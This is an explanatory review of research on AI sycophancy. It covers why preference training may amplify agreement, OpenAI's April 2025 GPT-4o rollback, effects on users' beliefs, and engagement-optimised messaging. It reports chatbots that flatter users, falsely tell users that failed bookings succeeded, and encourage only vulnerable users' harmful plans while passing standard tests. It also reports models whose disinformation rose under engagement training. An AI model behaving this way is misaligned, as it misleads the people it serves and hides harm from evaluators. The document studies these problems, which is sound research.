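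To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was. They then estimated which features predicted the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. More truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was slight.

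A separate test used 266 common misconceptions to compare answers that convincingly endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison was deliberately tough, as the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 drafts for its high score, and the workers couldn't look anything up. The results show that a persuasive falsehood can mislead labellers, but the test didn't measure how often they encounter one.

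*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of comparisons, including one from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding a chatbot for agreeing that the Earth is round, for example, does not show a bias towards flattery. Human preferences still favour unwarranted agreement in some cases, depending on the topic, how open the user seems and how the labelling is set up.

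Shapira and colleagues also found that reward models anyone can download favor agreement on some prompts but not others. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average reward scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, slightly more often with the challenge than with the suggestion.

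They then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and tried best-of-*N* selection, in which a chatbot drafts *N* answers and the reward model picks one. As *N* grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the bias on a different model's answers, so this result shows that the bias carries over from one model to another, although part of the effect is expected because selecting for a score produces more of whatever scores well. A chatbot also agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it, which suggests that the biased minority of prompts can outweigh the rest.

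Anthropic's own results were mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts reduced two forms of sycophancy, changing an answer to fit the user's belief and repeating the user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, repeated mistakes increased, as did biased feedback. The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

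### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of it. Although the company was explaining its own mistake, the accounts are detailed and unflattering.

OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

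OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because of too much focus on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the explanation to 29 April.

OpenAI gave more detail in its second post, on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

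This fits the theorem well. The primary reward apparently favoured correction strongly enough to limit agreement, and reducing its influence let a signal that favoured agreement take over. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it didn't publish a version of the model trained the same way but without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can say how much of the change the ratings caused.

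OpenAI's tests failed to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease. The company had therefore relied on user reactions twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason for launch.

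OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In the earlier post, it had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That measure should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but not with false answers they never discover.

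### Training on vulnerable users

OpenAI withdrew its update within days because nearly everyone could see the flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what might happen if only a few users rewarded bad answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

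When all users rewarded harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy, the chatbot encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or be violent. In political conversations, it agreed with extreme views. Another setting involved no ideology or flattery. The user wanted to book a flight, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it told people that the booking had gone through.

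It is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards such answers, so the researchers made the therapy setting harder by giving only 2% of the simulated users a tendency to reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot encouraged those users' destructive plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. The background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which could have identified them to the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left that description out. The theorem helps explain why 2% was enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever users have revealed about themselves, so the reward can be biased for a small group even if the average barely changes.

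Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. A developer could therefore publish a reassuring average for a chatbot that was harming a small group of people.

The experiment used a small language model in place of real users, which is a crude substitute for a person in distress. In one setting, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, simulated users take a harmful action, enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. These results are good evidence that ratings can reward targeted manipulation, but they give little indication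 of how common it is in deployed chatbots.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Another possible explanation is that models already agree too much before they are trained on approval. They learn from internet text, which is full of people agreeing with one another, and from polite example answers written by developers. Sharma and colleagues observed in 2023 that sycophancy was present at the start of reinforcement learning.

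Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this stage by stage. They used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each major stage of training. They applied three tests. The first challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. In the second, a user described their beliefs and asked which of two positions the model supported. The third was ELEPHANT. These are the average scores across the three models, as percentages:

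| Test | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| ELEPHANT | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

An unbiased model would side with the user half the time, scoring 50 on the opinion test. On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase came from learning example answers, before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

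OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final training stage, the largest late increase. That stage rewarded answers that pass an automatic check and used no approval signal, so approval can't be the only source of agreement.

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. Example answers and preference data produced it about equally per item. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and in every model the four datasets with the highest readings were all example answers. These often involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". The measure is only suggestive, since a dataset can produce the pattern without causing the behaviour. It also gives some support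 to the older account, because the preferred answers in the preference data had higher readings than the rejected ones in all three models.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may be more to blame than users' preferences. They acknowledge a gap in this argument. Much of the example data in these recipes came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Human approval could have shaped those models' answers, and the small models could then have copied them. Testing this would require copies of the leading commercial models from each stage of training, which their developers don't release. All three models in the study are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

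These results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which predicts whether preference training will raise or lower agreement from its starting level, but not what that level will be. If the direction depends on the data, one would expect a mixture of increases and decreases.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether sycophancy begins in pre-training, training on example answers or preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that they disagree partly because they were measuring two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim included in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is giving up an answer after the user objects.

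They also separate two quantities that most tests combine. The lead is how far ahead the model's own answer is before the user says anything, and the push is how much of that lead the user's claim removes. If a claim removes 2 units from each of two models, one with a lead of 1 will switch and one with a lead of 5 won't. Training after the base stage made the lead two to twenty times larger. A model with a larger lead changes its answer less often and so looks less sycophantic, but it may be giving the user's claim just as much weight. Users also have a harder time correcting its wrong answers.

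Every base model in the study already deferred to claims in the question, as measured by how far those claims shifted its answers. A professor's opinion moved the models more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong, which is a sensible way to treat evidence. Some of the effect wasn't deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor.

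Giving way under pressure had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without offering an argument or another answer, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every later version gave them up more often. On the questions where they were least sure, the released models backed down more than half the time. When the user named a wrong answer in the second message, models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had originally got right, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

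The models already had this habit after training on example answers. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so the effect again varied with the training recipe. Yao and colleagues tested mainly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions and without letting the models reason before answering.

Their result seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where base models abandoned correct answers more often than later versions did, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with invented citations, and graded free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's choice directly. A base model may keep its correct answer when someone merely objects, but abandon it when given a page of plausible argument for a wrong one.

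This evidence supports the second premise, that labellers and users favour unwarranted agreement, though the margin is modest and varies with the kind of conversation. The third premise holds for some prompts and some mixtures of reward, but it is false as a general statement about chatbots, because optimisation reduces sycophancy wherever the reward favours correction.

### Changing the training

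If the bias is in the reward, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a false stance, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising. This penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, divided by *β*. In the bookkeeper example, it is ln(7.39 ÷ 2.72) ÷ 2, or 0.5. Accepting the wrong figure then earns a reward of 0.5, the same as correcting it, and the share of accepting answers returns to 30%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least.

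The penalty doesn't reduce the original 30%. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy comes from earlier stages, only preventing amplification will leave most of it in place, and a developer would need a larger penalty or better example data. The method also requires software that can recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through tactful silence, and a model trained this way would tend to exploit the software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection. It remains to be tested whether this approach can preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

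As a simpler fix, Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation before the reward model scored it, which helped somewhat. They also compared the reward model with a judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, each chose the best of 4,096 drafts from a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the reward model's choices were still sycophantic. For the truth-preferring judge, the figure was about 25%, presumably because some sets of drafts contained no truthful answer.

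Filtering the training data was less reliable. Williams and colleagues asked another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the chatbot's scores on public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

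Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues for training mainly on what people reject, because errors are easier to specify than preferences. It is a position paper without experiments, and its evidence on sycophancy is weak. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than other chatbots, but in that study Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. Training on users' rejections can also cause the same problem as training on their approval. The simulated travellers gave a thumbs-down to honest reports of a failed booking, which taught the chatbot to hide the failure. Negative feedback is more promising when it comes from someone who has checked the facts.

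According to Yao and colleagues, a good training recipe would produce a model that keeps an answer it is confident in when a user objects without giving a reason, trusts reliable sources more than unreliable ones, and yields more readily when it was initially unsure. None of the models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one model. For instance, Qwen2.5 Instruct switched to a user's wrong answer almost every time when it was least sure of its own, but only about a quarter of the time when it was most sure.

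## What agreeable answers do to the people who receive them

A chatbot that agrees too readily could leave people with worse beliefs, and it could also make them return more often. The argument needs both claims to hold for the same kind of answer. If agreement misled people but annoyed them, they would tend to leave for a better chatbot, which would count against the fifth premise, that users and markets don't correct the damage. Agreement that people enjoyed would be harmless if it misled nobody.

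### Quarrels with friends and family

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both claims on people's personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, which is sycophancy in the broad sense. On requests for general advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% above that of human advisers, who endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which readers of a Reddit forum had decided that the user was in the wrong. In response to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

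The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The three figures average to 49, so this is probably a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The human rate for the Reddit disputes is zero only because the researchers chose posts that had gone against the poster, so anyone who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would look sycophantic by that measure. But the team got similar results using crowdworkers' judgements instead. According to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the tests took place between March and August 2025, so the models are no longer current.

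Three experiments with 2,405 Americans compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong, and read one reply. In the third, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the effect of agreement in points on a seven-point scale, with the approximate percentage change in brackets.

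| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, but still clear. The 95% confidence interval for willingness to make amends was −0.75 to −0.22. Participants also rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted them somewhat more. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

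A friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

The biggest weakness of the live chat experiment is that it compared two opposite stances with no neutral version. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap between the groups could therefore come from agreement raising people's conviction, from condemnation lowering it, or from both, though Cheng and colleagues note that people often read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts either, so some participants may have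 been right to feel more certain. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance influences people, but not that agreement left them further from the truth.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

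Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging ones made them less so. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average in intelligence, empathy and other good qualities. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, and they preferred and chose the validating ones. Users who think a chatbot is unbiased because it agrees with them have little reason to look for a second opinion.

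Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary chatbots, which are more relevant to most users, did not change attitudes. The harm in these experiments came from versions that researchers had told to be sycophantic. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which usually occur together. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, and others validated or disagreed with the user without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot could therefore be warm and still present the evidence on both sides. But a developer who trains a chatbot on users' enjoyment has no particular reason to include the opposing facts, because enjoyment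 depends on validation.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Two mathematical studies from early 2026 suggest that agreeable answers can mislead even a careful user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose its evidence.

Suppose the woman in Christchurch thinks there is a 30% chance that the institute is seeding clouds. Each time she brings up the theory, the chatbot mentions one piece of news. If the theory were true, 60% of relevant news would favour it, and if it were false, 40% would. As long as the chatbot picks items without regard to what she believes, each favourable item should multiply her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.

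Her starting odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Each favourable item multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after five they are 3.25, a probability of 76%. After ten, the probability is 96%.

But suppose the chatbot always finds something to support whatever she says. It would have given her a favourable item whether the theory was true or false, so each item should multiply her odds by 1 and leave her at 30%. She has mistaken five repetitions of her own opinion for independent reports.

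A chatbot that echoes her half the time is harder to correct for, because she would need to know how often it echoes people. Each item it gives her has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false, so five favourable items should bring her confidence in the theory to 46%. If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, they bring her to 76%, whichever kind of chatbot produced them. Since the theory is false, an impartial chatbot would produce five favourable items in a row only about 1% of the time, while the half-echoing one would do so about 17% of the time.

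The 60% and 40% figures come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026). The paper is about the small number of people who come to hold bizarre beliefs with great confidence after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, including that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. These cases can't show how common the problem is, and the simulations address only whether sycophancy could cause it.

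In each round of the simulation, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot receives two facts and reports one. In an impartial reply, the chatbot picks a fact at random, while in a sycophantic one it picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were.

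Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first barred the chatbot from inventing anything, which reduced the false certainty but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. They also gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, so the user had to work out only how often this one was sycophantic. This helped a lot, especially against very sycophantic chatbots, which were easier to recognize, but moderate sycophancy still misled some users. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

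The simulated user has no other source of information, whereas a real person worried about a vaccine may also ask a doctor or a sister, or read a newspaper. The results therefore apply best to someone who has stopped consulting other sources, and the rates shouldn't be read as forecasts.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a complementary result. They assume that a user holds each possible explanation *h* with probability p(*h*) and states a guess in proportion to those beliefs. The chatbot then gives an example *d* of the kind one would expect if the guess were true. Two quantities matter:

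- the user's belief in *h* after seeing *d* = p(*d* given *h*) × p(*h*) ÷ *S*
- the chance that the chatbot gives example *d* = *S*

In both lines, *S* is the sum of p(*d* given *g*) × p(*g*) over every possible guess *g*. The average belief after one exchange is the product of the two lines, summed over all examples. *S* cancels, leaving p(*h*), the belief the user started with, so on average people learn nothing from the conversation.

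Individual users' beliefs still change. If 100 people each began 30% confident that cloud seeding was happening and talked to such a chatbot for long enough, about 30 would end up almost certain that it was and about 70 almost certain that it wasn't. Their average belief would still be 30%, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no effect, although everyone had become far more certain without learning anything.

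### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a classic puzzle. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. These are the results for the five versions of the chatbot:

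| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% | not given separately |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence in the random, contradicting and confirming versions obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without stating anything false. The ordinary chatbot performed much like the one instructed to confirm guesses. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence. Seven in ten of them hadn't found the rule, so the drop was largely warranted and improved their calibration.

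The difference in discovery between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is large enough to be convincing. The other differences are less certain, and the one between confirming and contradicting guesses could easily be chance. More people also dropped out of the random version, which would inflate its success rate if the most confused ones left. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the ordinary chatbot may have taken a stated guess as a request for matching examples, so training on approval need not be the cause.

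### Evidence that chatbots moderate people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the claim that agreeable answers make people's judgement worse. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and which policies to support. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided with no chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The no-chat group, which Cheng and colleagues' study lacked, makes it possible to compare using a chatbot with not using one.

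The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used it. This convergence was clear in ten tasks, and the opposite appeared in only one. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions that had a correct answer. The likely reason is that even lopsided replies contained information people hadn't considered.

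Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The pessimistic story sounds plausible, which is a reason to be wary of it.

The ordinary chatbot's moderating effect largely disappeared with the more sycophantic one, and people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from those made without a chat. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore leave people worse off than a more balanced one would, even when it is no worse than having no advice.

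Participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, on problems a researcher had set. Someone who has believed for years that the government controls the rain may be much harder to persuade, and may ask for evidence on only one side. The effect was no smaller on the study's moral questions, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result as a quirk of investment puzzles. But the study provides little evidence about the effects of months of conversation with one chatbot on one subject.

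Other research suggests that chatbots can reduce false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs.

### How much agreement people want

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Participants preferred it in the studies by Cheng and by Rathje, where the alternative was a chatbot that condemned or challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an ordinary chatbot and found that people rated the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it for a later decision, and their stated willingness could affect which chatbot they got. These findings are consistent if people dislike disapproval but don't want constant praise either.

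In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. On a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

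People then talked to these versions about policy questions or used them for feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and satisfying than all the others, even though its instructions told it to stay respectful. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small preference for extra flattery could have gone unnoticed.

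If this pattern holds, selecting chatbots by user satisfaction would make a very accurate chatbot more agreeable, but only up to the ordinary level. That is better than agreement increasing without limit, but the chatbot would still become less accurate. The pattern also supports the second premise, because users gave lower ratings to the version that resisted falsehoods best.

The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, so in that task the frank assistant had no obvious advantage to offset its lower ratings. Supportive language may also help, since a nervous writer might act on gentle criticism but ignore blunt criticism. However, a rating of "satisfying" doesn't show whether the user appreciated tact or the absence of criticism.

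### From a good rating to the next chatbot

Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy sustains itself because people like sycophantic chatbots and return to them, and developers then train on their reactions, which makes the next chatbot more agreeable. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People rate agreeing replies above disapproving ones | Experiments by Cheng and colleagues | Observed |
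| They intend to use the agreeing chatbot again | A survey question in the same experiments | Observed as an intention |
| They actually return more often | Field data on pleasant chatbots, with agreement not isolated | Inferred |
| Developers use people's reactions to train or choose models | Accounts published by OpenAI and Meta | Observed at those companies |
| The next chatbot agrees more as a result | Simulated users, and OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update | Inferred for most products |

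The third step matters most for the claim that sycophancy "drives engagement", which Cheng and colleagues state as a finding. Their participants rated how likely they would be to use the chatbot again for similar questions, immediately after one conversation. The researchers did not measure whether participants returned, and intentions stated that early may not predict later use.

In the closest field evidence from earlier research, Meta's users were more likely to stay if they had left more hearts on their first day, and a retrained chatbot raised next-day returns in a live trial. Neither result separates the effect of agreement from that of humour, speed, helpfulness or anything else people like. A direct test would randomly give some customers a less sycophantic chatbot and compare their return visits with those of other customers over several months. The companies could easily run this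 test, but they might not want to publish the results.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy across successive models, which the whole loop should have produced if it were strong. The ordinary chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of these models. Developers may be restraining the loop, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update, or it may be weak to begin with.

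### Errors that nobody else sees

When a newspaper prints a false story, thousands of people read it. One of them may notice the error and write in, and the paper can publish a correction for the same readers. When a chatbot gives a false answer that agrees with its user, usually only that user reads it, and they are less likely to spot the mistake because it matches what they already thought.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare chatbot flattery with human flattery. People often flatter a boss in meetings, where colleagues can roll their eyes or object. A chatbot's flattery usually has no witnesses, and they call it a "private mirror". Their argument is theoretical, but it identifies a real difference between chatbots and the media that fact-checkers usually monitor.

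Several ordinary means of correction depend on other people seeing the error. Fact-checkers and friends can't correct an answer unless the user shows it to them. The company has the conversation in its logs, but it has no reason to look if the user is satisfied. Withdrawing a faulty model changes only future answers, so when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, people kept whatever beliefs they had formed over the weekend.

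Private errors can also add up without looking like a trend. A false rumour pushes many people in the same direction, so a pollster may notice it. Sycophantic answers reinforce whatever each person already believed, and Batista and Griffiths' calculation shows how the average belief can stay the same while confidence grows on every side. People would enter public arguments more certain and less able to say where their certainty came from. That would damage calibration and traceability even if the population's average accuracy didn't change.

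The number affected could be large even if the proportion is tiny. Conlon and Schwardmann cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If a hypothetical one in a thousand became more convinced of something false in a given week, that would be 900,000 people, each in a different conversation that nobody else had read. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that many more people might have received useful information in the same week, also in private.

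Privacy can also help people correct mistaken beliefs. Someone who would never admit a doubt in front of friends may ask a chatbot about it, and can change their mind without losing face. Whether they do depends on how the chatbot answers a person who has already made their view clear.

Privacy also limits the spread of an error, because a false answer that stays in one conversation misleads one person. It affects the public when the user bases a vote on it, repeats it to a neighbour or posts it online. When the woman in Christchurch posts her screenshot on Facebook, more people can believe the claim, but someone at the weather institute can also see it and reply.

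## What happens to accuracy when content competes for an audience

When the woman in Christchurch posts her screenshot on Facebook, it competes with everything else her friends could read. Headlines, adverts and campaign leaflets have always competed like this, and have often been less accurate as a result. A developer can now also train a language model on the results of this competition, so that it writes more of the content that attracts an audience. This training should make the model more accurate if audiences prefer accurate content, but if they choose for other reasons, accuracy may fall or hardly change.

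Meta's AdLlama study measured clicks but not accuracy. Studies that have checked accuracy used simulated audiences or paid participants, so their results are better evidence of what competition can do than of what it has done on real platforms.

### Training a model on winning messages

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, then checked the models' writing for deception. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the ancient god Moloch symbolizes competition that leaves everyone worse off.

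In the social media task, a model reads a news article and writes two posts about it, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulates 20 people, each with a short biography. Each simulated person reads both posts, writes down some thoughts and picks one to like, and the post with the most votes wins. The sample biographies in the paper belong to film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so this is not a typical news audience. The simulated people don't see the article, so they can't tell whether a post reports it correctly.

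The sales task works the same way but uses descriptions of electronics from Amazon, and the election task uses biographies of candidates for the US Congress. Each task has 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

El and Zou trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people wrote about the two messages. If several of them liked a post because it gave the number of victims, the model can learn that reason as well as which post won.

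The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the test items, and the larger GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and problem | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
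| Elections: "disinformation" | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts per thousand to 48, so about 95% of posts still passed the check. The 7.5% means that Qwen's win rate was 7.5 percentage points above an even 50%. It doesn't measure how many more likes a post would get on a real platform.

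Llama, the other model in the experiment, also won more contests after training, but its rate of disinformation fell from about 78 posts per thousand to 55.

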